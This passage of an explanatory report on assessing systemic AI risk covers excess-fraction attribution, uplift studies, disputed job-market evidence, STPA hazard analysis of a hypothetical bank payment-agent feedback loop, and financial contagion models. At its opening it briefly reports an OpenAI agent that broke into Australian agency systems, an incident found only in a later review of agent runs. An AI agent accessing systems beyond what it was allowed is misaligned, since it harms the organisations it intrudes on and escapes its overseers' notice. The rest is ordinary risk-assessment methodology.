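Anthony Albanese said at his *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and that there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better.

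This breach was easy to attribute because one company ran the agent and had records of what it did. Even so, OpenAI's security team found it only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". An assessor who counted AI break-ins at Australian agencies on 1 September would have missed it. If a criminal had run a freely downloadable model on his own computer, no company would have had records to review, and the agency might never have learned that an AI was involved.

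Reporting rules can shorten such delays. Japan's deadline of a few days let the commission publish figures for early October before the month ended. Some laws now cover AI companies directly. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

Quick reports can be incomplete, though. In 197 of Japan's 830 reports, the company did not yet know how many people were affected. The figures also exclude finance and telecommunications companies, which report to other authorities. A sensible system would require a quick first report and a fuller one later, with a question on AI's role that has at least four possible answers: confirmed, suspected, ruled out and not examined. Otherwise, a blank answer could mean either that AI played no part or that nobody checked. Even a perfect reporting system would record only what happened, so an assessor would still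 have to estimate what would have happened without AI.

### Harms with several causes

Suppose a thief steals customer records from a shop, a language model uses them to write convincing scam messages, and a bank releases the victims' payments without checks. If all three were necessary, removing any one would have prevented the whole loss, so the excess fraction is 100% for each.

These fractions can correctly add up to 300% because each compares the world with a different counterfactual, so they are not shares of one total. In the case of the three interchangeable models, each model's fraction was zero, although together the models had a large effect. Complexity, one of Hacker and colleagues' four criteria for systemic risk, covers outcomes that "simple linear models of cause and effect" cannot explain. Excess fractions will therefore often fail to add up for the harms that most interest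 a systemic-risk assessor.

This is less of a problem for prevention than it seems. If removing any one of the causes would stop the fraud, someone can remove whichever is cheapest, which might mean adding the check the bank lacked. Compensation is harder because a court or regulator has to divide the cost fairly, and the excess fractions don't provide a rule for doing so.

### Has AI reduced entry-level employment?

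Slow harms sometimes have no specific event to investigate. For example, economists have carefully studied how AI affects jobs for young people, and they still disagree.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

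*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. It found that AI chatbots had essentially no effect on either, and ruled out an average effect larger than 1%.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Danish figure is an average over workers of all ages, so it could hide a fall in the hiring of beginners. The studies also cover different countries and use different counterfactuals. The American study compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so its estimate of AI's effect may include the effects of anything else that hit young programmers especially hard after 2022. Interest rates rose sharply that year, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for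 shocks that affect a whole firm, but a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers first.

The Danish study compares people and workplaces that took up chatbots with others that did not. This controls better for interest rates, which affect both groups. But if AI lowers demand for a whole occupation, that also affects both groups, and the comparison will miss it.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Both findings can be true, since a graduate who stays at university or takes a different job is not unemployed. Fewer young people are probably getting exposed jobs, but how much of the decline AI explains is unsettled. An assessor who used only one of these findings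 as the base rate could badly underestimate or overestimate the harm.

### The shrinking AI-free baseline

Each of these comparisons needs people or firms that AI has not affected, and such people and firms are becoming rare. Jackson and colleagues expect that data on cyberattacks carried out without advanced language models will become harder to find, because attackers will use AI in ways that are not obvious.

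Suppose AI doubles the success rate of an attack from 1% to 2%. Comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't gives an excess fraction of 50%. If half of the supposedly AI-free attackers also use AI, their success rate is 1.5%, and the excess fraction appears to be 25%. If all of them use it, the fraction falls to zero and AI appears to have no effect.

Old data can serve as a baseline for a while, but defences, targets and attackers all change. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the only way to estimate what AI adds may eventually be an uplift study, which creates a baseline on purpose. Researchers let some participants use AI, forbid it to the others, and compare how well they do. If participants are assigned at random and the groups are large enough, other differences between the groups should roughly cancel out.

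A 2025 experiment by METR shows why measuring AI's effect is better than asking people what AI did for them. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but people's impressions of what AI contributes may be no more reliable now.

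When METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, it found a baseline without AI harder to maintain. Some programmers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. Those tasks were probably ones where AI helps most, so the remaining sample would understate its benefit.

Uplift studies also tend to be small. Suppose 2 of 20 participants complete a dangerous task without AI and 6 of 20 complete it with AI. The success rate has tripled, yet a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time. A null result from a study this small is therefore weak evidence of safety. Like any capability test, even a large, convincing study would not measure how many people attempt the task or how often their targets stop them.

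### Methods from medicine and climate science

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem with smoking. A doctor can rarely prove that cigarettes caused one patient's lung cancer. But smokers get the disease roughly 20 times as often as people who have never smoked, and if r is that ratio, the excess fraction among smokers is

(r − 1) / r = 19/20 = 95%

With a ratio this high, other differences between smokers and non-smokers probably explain at most a small part of the excess. For AI, the ratio will often be much lower. At a ratio of 1.2, the excess fraction is 17%, and a modest difference between the groups could explain all of it.

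Some of epidemiology's checks should carry over well, such as looking at an outcome that the suspected cause cannot affect. In Japan, investigators could count reports of lost laptops and misaddressed letters. If those also jumped in October, companies had probably become more diligent about reporting. If only break-ins jumped, that explanation would be much weaker, although a new software flaw could still be responsible.

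Epidemiologists also correct for late reports. If half of all incidents usually reach a database within three months, and the database holds ten incidents from a week three months ago, the true number for that week is probably about twenty. This works only if the delays are fairly stable, and it cannot account for incidents that nobody ever reports.

Climate scientists have gone further and attributed single events, at least in terms of probability. They run a climate model many times with human emissions and many times without, and count how often an event as extreme as the real one occurs. If its yearly probability is p₁ with emissions and p₀ without, the share of the risk due to emissions is

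1 − p₀/p₁

This is the excess fraction, calculated from probabilities instead of counts. If emissions raise the probability of a heatwave from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250, the fraction is 75%. *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) found it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a hot summer, which corresponds to a fraction of at least 50%.

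The method is attractive for AI because it does not require a long series of similar disasters, but it depends on a trustworthy simulation of the world without AI. Climate models are based on well-tested physics, and scientists can check them against more than a century of temperature records. Nobody has a comparable model of cybercrime or the labour market, and validating one would be hard.

The approach is more promising for a narrow system with good records. One of the ten banks could replay last year's payments through its old screening rules and count how many would have been late. It could also keep an AI-free baseline by sending a random 5% of new payments through the old rules. This would cost the bank little and give a good estimate of the agent's own mistakes.

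Comparing payments handled by the AI agent with those handled by the old rules would give a poor estimate of the damage from the feedback loop. Suppose the agent's mistakes delay 1% of the payments it handles. The loop between the banks leaves them short of cash and delays another 10% of all payments, including those handled by the old rules. The bank would see delays of 11% with the agent and 10% without it, and conclude that AI is responsible for one percentage point. The true figure is 11, because there would be no loop without the agents. Measuring the full effect would require comparing whole payment systems with and without AI agents, and there are few of those to compare.

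## Systems-theoretic hazard analysis

In the ten banks' feedback loop, payments stop even though no component has failed. The engineer Nancy Leveson starts from accidents like this in *STPA Handbook*, arguing that accidents can come from component failures but also from "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed".

Her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), dates from the early 2000s and treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines keep a system safe by giving commands and watching the results. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, for example because a command comes too late or is based on wrong information. The misleading lamp at Three Mile Island fits this description.

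In systems-theoretic hazard analysis, a part can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe. An agent designed to hold payments to late banks has a failure rate of zero if it does so every time. Improving its reliability or adding a backup would not make it safer.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding hazards, based on STAMP. An analyst working for the banking supervisor could apply its four steps to the ten banks as follows.

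### Losses and hazards

FMEA starts from a system's parts, whereas STPA starts from the outcomes that people want to avoid. The analyst first lists the losses, meaning things that customers, banks or anyone else affected value and could lose. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, which adapts STPA to AI, recommend four to six losses and never more than ten. Three are enough for this example:

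- L1: People and firms cannot make or receive payments.
- L2: A bank fails.
- L3: Fraudsters take money from customers or banks.

Next, the analyst draws a boundary around what the people responsible can control and lists the hazards inside it. The word has a narrower meaning in STPA than elsewhere. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put up a fence on that roof but not on the neighbour's. For the banks, a rush of withdrawals is not a hazard in this sense, because no bank decides when its customers want their money. The hazards are states in which a rush of withdrawals, or a new type of fraud, would do serious damage:

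- H1: Many banks are holding payments to one another at the same time (leads to L1 and L2).
- H2: The agents at several banks have the same fault at the same time (leads to L1, L2 and L3).

STPA leaves the choice of system boundary to the analyst, and which hazards the analysis identifies depends heavily on that choice. An assessor at one bank would probably draw the boundary around her own bank, since that is all she controls. She would then treat the other nine banks' late payments as outside conditions, and H1 would not be on her list of hazards. The supervisor's analyst can include all ten banks, both suppliers and the supervisor.

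### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down are commands, which STPA calls control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Every controller, human or machine, has some way of choosing its commands. It also has a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls. A simple version for the banks looks like this as a table:

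| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | The ten banks | Sets rules on holding payments; orders banks to release them | Annual risk assessments; balances at the end of each day |
| Supplier A | The model at seven banks | Installs or withdraws an update | Error reports from customers |
| A bank's payments team | The bank's agent | Sets its instructions; overrides a hold | A list of held payments |
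| Agent | The bank's payments | Releases, holds or blocks a payment | The bank's balance; which incoming payments are late |

Supplier B has the same position as supplier A, with three banks below it.

The links missing from the diagram are as useful as the ones it shows. The supervisor gets no information from the suppliers, so she may not know that seven banks use the same model. Nobody can see the total value of held payments across the ten banks while it is rising. An agent can detect that a payment is late but not why, so its process model cannot distinguish a bank about to fail from one that is temporarily slow to pay.

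### Unsafe control actions

The third step takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities. The controller may not give the command when it is needed, may give it when it is unsafe, may give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or may keep it up for too long or too short a time. For three of the banks' commands, the analyst might write:

| | Agent holds a payment to another bank | Supplier A withdraws an update | Supervisor orders banks to release held payments |
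| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The other bank is about to fail, and the money is lost | The update is faulty, and seven banks keep using it | The banks go on waiting for one another |
| Given wrongly | The other bank is sound but late, and other agents are holding payments too | The update was sound, and the old version has a known flaw | One bank really is failing, and the others lose what they send it |
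| Wrong time or order | The hold comes just before a deadline, so the other bank has no time to borrow | The supplier acts before warning the banks, and seven agents restart at midday | The order comes after the last settlement of the day |
| Wrong duration | The hold continues after the other bank has recovered | Does not apply, because a withdrawal happens only once | The order lapses while banks are still short of cash |

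A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. An example is "The agent holds a payment when the receiving bank is sound but late and other agents are holding payments too (H1)."

Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. The agent's column lists both holding a payment and not holding it, since each is right in some circumstances and dangerous in others. An FMEA table lists only failures, so it has no place for an action that is dangerous only in some circumstances.

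### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst asks why each unsafe control action might happen. Take the supervisor who does not order the banks to release payments in time. There could be several reasons:

- She sees the banks' balances only at the end of the day, but the agents react to one another every second.
- She sees ten banks short of cash and assumes that each has its own problem.
- Her rules require a request from a bank first, and each bank thinks another is at fault.
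- She gives the order, but the agents have no setting for it, so employees have to release thousands of payments by hand.

Each scenario suggests a safety requirement. The banks could report held payments to the supervisor every minute, and the agents could have a setting that lets her release small payments at all ten banks at once. For H2, the suppliers could install each update at one bank before the others. The agents could also wait ten minutes before holding a payment, because they act in seconds and the supervisor needs minutes.

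The analyst has now found the feedback loop and the people who could do something about it. But he still had to think of the crucial context, that other agents are holding payments too. The four questions make him more likely to think of it, but they don't guarantee that he will.

### Adapting STPA to AI

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems and noted what they had to change. They call the resulting version Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, or PHASE.

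| System | Type of AI | Who decides | Sources of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies (Netherlands) | Linear regression, a simple statistical model | A physician | A published paper and talks with the developers |
| Insulin doses from an artificial pancreas (Canada) | Reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error | The AI | Regular meetings with two researchers over eight months |
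| Storyboards for videos | A model that turns text into images | An artist | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

STPA comes from fields where people mostly agree on what counts as an accident. Harms from AI are more contested, so PHASE also covers poor performance, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and social harms, such as a loss of privacy. Nobody is in physical danger from the storyboards, but the losses for them include creativity and diversity.

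PHASE also allows an AI system to change its place in the control structure. If a hospital lets physicians ignore the sepsis alarm, the alarm is feedback and the physician is in charge. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm is a command and the software is above the physician in the diagram. The software is identical in both hospitals and would score the same on an accuracy test, but a false alarm is more dangerous in the second because the physician has less freedom to disregard it.

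Rismani and colleagues also add loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change after the analysis. For example, if supplier A releases an update that detects late payments sooner, the feedback loop runs faster even though no bank has changed its agent's instructions. The supervisor's analysis is then out of date.

The analyses produced 33 unsafe control actions for the sepsis warning and 47 for the storyboards. Most of them, 21 of the 33 and 38 of the 47, occur during data preparation and product development, before anyone uses the system. In one storyboard scenario, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements has too many reviews to do and delivers its requirements late, so the product team goes ahead with outdated filters. A test of the finished model might reveal that the filters are bad, but not that the same thing will happen with the next model. The share is high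 partly because two of the three boundaries that Rismani and colleagues drew for each system enclosed development work.

The case studies are good evidence that STPA's concepts fit AI systems, but much weaker evidence that the method uncovers hazards other analysts would miss. The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked them against the literature and with experts. The hospital was still running the sepsis software in the background, where it could not influence treatment, so there was no accident record to compare with the analysis. None of the systems is an AI agent like the banks'. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect a map of who has control to be useful for agents too.

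### Comparisons with FMEA and fault trees

The evidence on whether STPA works better than older methods comes mostly from cars, trains and aircraft. Sulaman and colleagues note that many early comparisons came from people who had helped develop STPA. In one, the analysts found 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from two official analyses. That may be a real improvement, but independent tests are more convincing.

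In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested three methods on 21 engineering and computing students in Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA on one system, FMEA on another and fault trees on a third, so every system was analysed once with each method. The systems were a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

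| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The groups took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA but listed about 36% more requirements, so they listed slightly more per minute. They used nearly all of the two hours with STPA and might have listed more if they had been given longer.

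Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of correct answers found. But they had no independent list of correct answers, and the three averages add up to exactly 100%, so the figure seems to be each method's share of everything the groups wrote down. A group could raise it by listing more requirements, whether or not the extra ones mattered. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each group handed in a joint list and the comparison involves only nine lists, three for each method.

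Sulaman and colleagues found less of a difference. One of them analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with STPA, and another, who had not seen the results, analysed it with FMEA. They took about the same time and found 22 and 21 hazards. When Sulaman and colleagues matched the two lists, they had 30 distinct hazards:

| Found with | Number of hazards |
| --- | --- |
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
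| FMEA only | 8 |

(Their text gives 13, 9 and 8, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries.)

Both lists contained plenty of software errors, although some of STPA's supporters have said that FMEA cannot identify them. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as late signals. Two of the hazards found only with STPA involved interactions between components, while none of those found only with FMEA did. Leveson's theory predicts this, but the difference is tiny. With one analyst per method, it is also impossible to tell whether the lists differ because of the methods or the analysts.

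Leveson writes that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, and it may well identify some, but in this case the FMEA analyst found eight hazards that the STPA analyst missed.

The overlap between the lists even gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish and have m in common, the total is about

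N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

The STPA and FMEA analysts found 30 distinct hazards between them. The STPA analyst found 22, the FMEA analyst found 19, and 11 were on both lists. The estimated total is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, which leaves about eight hazards on neither list. This is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the two methods find hazards independently, and some hazards are presumably hard to notice with any method. The estimate is still a useful check, but it requires two lists.

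### Do analysts agree with one another?

If two people apply the same method to the same system and list very different risks, the results depend heavily on the analyst. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues checked for this problem in STPA and two other methods that consider whole systems. With EAST-BL, analysts map the links between tasks, people and information, then consider what would happen if a link broke. With Net-HARMS, they consider what can go wrong with each task, then what new risks arise when these problems combine. Participants used the methods on two occasions, and the researchers checked how consistent and accurate their results were.

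STPA produced the longest lists of risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) helps clarify what such a grade means. It tested STAMP-CAST, which applies Leveson's theory to past accidents. Thirty people who work in safety or related fields analysed a 2018 crash in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, then analysed it again four weeks later. The researchers supplied a finished control structure and 17 contributory factors, so participants only had to assign each factor to a link in the structure and classify it.

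Even so, their second analysis matched their first on an average of only 54% of choices. Among ten experienced participants, the typical agreement between two people was 57%. The researchers had set 80% as the acceptable level. STPA analysts also have to draw the structure and think of the hazards, so they probably agree less.

STAMP-CAST still produced more agreement between people than the two rival methods in the test. The typical correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.31 and 0.34. The measure, called the Matthews correlation coefficient, compares two lists drawn from the same set of possible items:

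MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

where H is the number of hits (items on both lists), M the misses, F the false alarms and C the items that both people left out. A perfect match gives 1 and a random one about 0. Suppose there are 100 possible risks, and experts list 20 of them. An analyst also lists 20, of which 12 match. Then H is 12, M and F are 8, C is 72, and the coefficient is 0.5. A "moderate" score can therefore mean that an analyst missed 40% of what the experts found.

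STPA performed best overall in another comparison. McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, tested it alongside EAST-BL, Net-HARMS and FRAM, a method that examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. They applied the methods to a hypothetical workplace with hazardous manual tasks. Measured against a benchmark analysis, STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the highest Matthews correlation. However, a different analyst used each of the four methods, so STPA's better results could be due to the analyst's skill.

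The most practical finding concerns teamwork. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared people's Net-HARMS analyses with one that experts had prepared. Individuals did poorly, but their combined results were much better. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If each analyst finds 40% of the hazards, and which ones they find is a matter of chance, five analysts together will find

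1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

In practice, analysts with similar training will overlook some of the same hazards, so the gain will be smaller. A combined list also includes every analyst's false alarms. But experts who reviewed the false alarms in Dallat and colleagues' study thought some might be credible risks, so the experts' own list was probably incomplete. Reviewing a false alarm takes some time, but missing a hazard could do much more harm. Rismani and colleagues also recommend comparing lists from several analysts, ideally with different backgrounds.

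Combining methods may help for the same reason. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, held three one-day workshops with eight or nine people from the industry at each. The workshops dealt with driverless trucks, automated coal cutting and a remotely operated coal plant. Participants spent about 75 minutes on each of four methods and rated them from 1 to 5:

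| Method | Overall effectiveness | Ease of learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAfER, which looks at how people make decisions, including by guessing or copying others | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID, a general discussion of hazards, causes and controls | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks failures | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The differences in the methods' effectiveness ratings are too small to matter. The ratings come from about 17 people at most, because the final surveys from one workshop are missing, and they measure participants' opinions after a first try. Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method was sufficient, and the similar scores don't contradict this. They suggest starting with STPA's control diagram, which helped participants see how people and machines interact, and then using parts of the other methods.

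### Long lists without a ranking

STPA has no step for estimating probabilities, and Sulaman and colleagues note that it has none for ranking hazards by severity either. This becomes a problem as the analysis grows. Rismani and colleagues say that an analyst can typically find at least two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. At that rate, the 47 unsafe control actions in the storyboard analysis would produce 94 to 235 scenarios, and few teams have time to deal with them all.

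Leaving probabilities out is defensible, because for a new AI system they would mostly be guesses, and many safety requirements are easy enough to adopt without them. Installing an update at one bank before the other six takes little extra effort, so it is probably worth doing even if faulty updates are rare. But a ten-minute wait before every hold has a real drawback, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often banks fail and how often the loop would otherwise start. Analysts can use STPA to identify both possibilities, but not to weigh one against the other.

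Hassall and colleagues suggest feeding STPA's results into FMECA and rating them with a risk matrix. This would produce a ranking but also bring back the matrix's ranking errors.

The lack of numbers matters most near a tipping point. A shortfall levels off if each bank holds back 10 cents per missing euro, but not if it holds back 12. The control structure, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios are the same in both cases. An analyst using STPA can therefore tell the supervisor that the loop exists, but not which side of the threshold the banks are on.

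### Risks that nobody controls

In a control structure, commands go down and feedback goes up, but many of the connections that make a risk systemic run sideways, between equals. The ten banks lend to one another, but none controls another. PHASE draws such links as horizontal arrows and does not count them as commands, so the four questions do not apply to them directly. The analyst in the example found the loop because holding a payment happens to be a command an agent gives. He could more easily have missed a rumour spreading among the banks' customers, which can empty a bank without anyone giving a command. Rismani and colleagues accept that describing everything as control and feedback leaves out much of how people influence one another.

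STPA also needs a system boundary that includes someone who can act. For the image generator, Rismani and colleagues found a boundary around "use of the demo" too vague to determine which hazards anyone could control, because people can use such a tool for almost anything. They narrowed it to a single output, such as a storyboard for one video, where an artist chooses the prompts and decides what to publish. This made the analysis possible but excluded the effect that millions of generated images might have on public trust in photographs.

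The same problem is worse for Kasirzadeh's path to catastrophe, in which many smaller harms slowly weaken institutions. An analyst could put a government at the top of the diagram, with laws as its commands. But laws can take years to have an effect, and feedback is poor because nobody can say how much of the damage AI caused. The analyst would also need agreement on what counts as a loss, but people disagree about whether some of the changes are harmful.

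All the STPA tests described here covered systems with clear boundaries, such as a train door, a set of brakes, a manual job or a mine. Researchers who had a benchmark compared STPA with another analysis, not with a record of later accidents. The results should apply fairly well to a hospital's sepsis alarm or one bank's payment agent. They are less certain to apply to a whole payment system, even one with a supervisor, and provide very little evidence about risks to society at large.

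Discovering that a controller is missing can still be useful. If the analyst finds that nobody has the power to make supplier A withdraw a faulty update, legislators could give the supervisor that power. If the banks had instead downloaded a free model and run it on their own computers, its developer could not withdraw it. The supervisor would have to find out which banks use the model and then order each one separately to withdraw it.

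## Network models of how failures spread

An analyst needs a network model to calculate how far the ten banks' feedback loop would spread. The model represents a system as parts joined by links and computes how a failure passes along them. Economists have modelled banks this way for more than two decades, so most of the evidence on how well such models work comes from finance.

### A default cascade

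Modellers call the parts of a network nodes. In a model of lending, each node is a bank and each link is a debt, with an amount and a direction. A bank fails once its losses reach its capital, which is what it would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid all its debts.

Take four of the ten banks. Bank A owes bank B €8 million, B owes C €6 million, and C owes D €4 million. (The letters have nothing to do with suppliers A and B.) B has capital of €6 million, C has €5 million and D has €8 million. Now suppose that A fails. Bank i also fails if

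(1 − r) × Σ Lⱼᵢ ≥ Kᵢ

where Lⱼᵢ is what a failed bank j owes bank i, Kᵢ is bank i's capital, and r is the share of a failed bank's debts that its creditors recover. The modeller applies this rule to every surviving bank, adds any new failures to the sum, and repeats until a round produces no more. The outcome depends on r:

| Share recovered | B's loss (€ million) | C's loss | D's loss | Banks that fail after A |
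| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8 | 6 | 4 | B and C |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 0 | B |
| 50% | 4 | 0 | 0 | None |

C never lent to A, so an assessor at C who checked its borrowers one by one would have looked only at B, which seemed healthy.

The model also shows where extra capital would help most. With no recovery, another €2.1 million at B would save both B and C. The same amount at C, which has the least capital, would save only C, and at D it would change nothing.

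More links can make a network safer or more dangerous. If B had lent €2 million to each of four banks instead of €8 million to A, no single failure could bring B down, but B could then lose money if any of the four failed. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017) describes how links that normally spread risk thinly can instead carry it from bank to bank.

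### What a failed bank can repay

The recovery rate in this cascade is an assumption. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe's clearing model of 2001 calculates it from what each bank owns:

pᵢ = min{eᵢ + Σⱼ Πⱼᵢpⱼ, p̄ᵢ}

Here p̄ᵢ is what bank i owes in total and pᵢ is what it pays. It has eᵢ from outside the network, and it receives a share Πⱼᵢ of whatever each bank j pays. So a bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, in proportion to what it owes each creditor.

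If the four banks owe money only to one another, their capital implies that B owns €4 million besides its loan to A, and C owns €3 million besides its loan to B. If A pays nothing, B pays its €4 million to C, which then has €7 million and can pay D the €4 million it owes. Only B fails as a result, whereas C also failed in the cascade with no recovery because B's remaining €4 million was treated as worthless.

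The calculation is harder when banks owe money in a circle, because what each can pay depends on what the others pay. Eisenberg and Noe's method starts by assuming that every bank pays in full, finds the banks that cannot, recalculates the payments, and repeats until the list of failed banks stops changing. Caccioli and colleagues note that the problem has only one solution under a mild condition, which holds if every bank starts with some capital.

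In this model, losses pass from one bank to another but don't grow. A's €8 million shortfall costs B €6 million and C €2 million. A later version by Rogers and Veraart adds the cost of default itself, for example when a failed bank has to sell its assets quickly at a low price. In the example, B's assets would have to lose more than three-quarters of their value before C failed too.

To examine the worst case, many studies assume that creditors recover nothing from a failed bank. This seems close to the truth for payments that stop on a single afternoon, since C needs the money that day, and valuing the failed bank's assets and negotiating with its creditors take much longer. The clearing model is a better guide to how much each party will have lost a year later.

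### Distress before default

Banks can lose money on a loan before the borrower defaults, simply because repayment looks less certain. Battiston and colleagues proposed a measure called DebtRank in 2012 to account for this. *DebtRank-transparency* (2013) describes it as the fraction of a network's total economic value that trouble at one or more banks could affect. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the update rule:

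hⱼ(t+1) = min{1, hⱼ(t) + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ Δhᵢ(t)}

where hⱼ is bank j's distress, from 0 (unharmed) to 1 (all its capital gone), and Δhᵢ is the latest increase in bank i's distress. The weight Wᵢⱼ is what i owes j divided by j's capital, up to a maximum of 1.

In the example, the weights are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and 0.5 from C to D. If A loses half its capital, B's distress rises to 0.5, then C's to 0.5, then D's to 0.25. Together, B, C and D lose €7.5 million of their €19 million in capital, or 39%. A default cascade model would show no effect, because A has not failed.

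DebtRank probably overstates the effect of moderate shocks, since a bank with half its capital left will usually still repay its debts in full. It seems more useful for ranking banks by the harm their distress could cause than for predicting the size of a loss.

Banks can also be linked without lending to each other. If several hold the same asset and one has to sell, the price falls and all of them lose money. Caccioli and colleagues review models that represent these links as a network with two kinds of node, banks and assets. Such a network is the closest match in finance to banks that share an AI model. Supplier A's model takes the place of an asset, as a node linked to seven banks, and a common-cause failure is the failure of that node.

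### Networks that depend on each other

A payment network needs data centres, data centres need electricity, and a power grid needs computers to control it. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2009) models how failures pass back and forth between two networks that depend on each other.

In a small invented example, six power stations stand in a line in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6. Six servers also form a line, but in the order 3–1–5–2–6–4. Each station needs the server with the same number, and each server needs its station. As in the model, a node works only if it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network. Then station 2 fails:

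| Step | What happens | Still working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Station 2 fails and cuts station 1 off from the rest | Stations 3, 4, 5 and 6; all servers |
| 2 | Servers 1 and 2 lose power, which cuts off servers 3 and 5 | Stations 3, 4, 5 and 6; servers 4 and 6 |
| 3 | Stations 3 and 5 lose their servers, which leaves stations 4 and 6 with no link between them | No connected network |

If the stations had not needed the servers, four of the six would have kept running. The later text *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives a similar example in which one power station's failure blacks out more than half the system.

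A single network with a few hubs, nodes with far more links than the rest, withstands random failures well because they rarely hit a hub. In their model of interdependent networks, however, Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs increase vulnerability to random failures. A likely reason is that a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, which is easy to cut off. An assessor who judged each network separately could therefore prefer the more dangerous design.

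The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network falls apart gradually as more nodes fail, while interdependent networks can collapse abruptly. A record of minor failures would then be little help in judging how close an interdependent system is to a major one.

These results come from a mathematical model that assumes very strict dependence. Real data centres have generators, and many power stations can run for a while without remote control. These backups weaken the effect, so the model gives assessors more reason to look for mutual dependence than to expect a collapse.

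### How well the models have done in finance

Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reviewed studies that simulated one bank's failure and calculated which others would follow. On the whole, the studies suggested that such cascades are unlikely but possible in some countries, and that a cascade could bring down a substantial part of a banking system. Upper thought the models might correctly show whether contagion could be a problem, and perhaps which banks could start it. He thought they were less suited to stress testing or comparing policies in a crisis, because the banks in them do not react to events.

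The clearing model helps explain why the simulated cascades are usually small. Suppose a bank with capital of €4 million loses €10 million, leaving it €6 million short. If it owes only a fifth of its debts to other banks, they lose at most €1.2 million together, and its other creditors bear the rest. Glasserman and Young (2015) used this kind of reasoning in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* to derive general limits on contagion. Calculating these limits requires each bank's size, its debts relative to its capital, and the share of those debts owed to other financial firms, but not a full map of who owes whom.

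Glasserman and Young also stress that models of simple spillovers leave out bankruptcy costs and the losses that follow when lenders lose confidence. Their reassuring result about unpaid loans therefore does not extend to panics.

Neither result shows that the models can predict a crisis. Governments often rescue large banks before a cascade fully unfolds, so modelers have few cases for backtesting.

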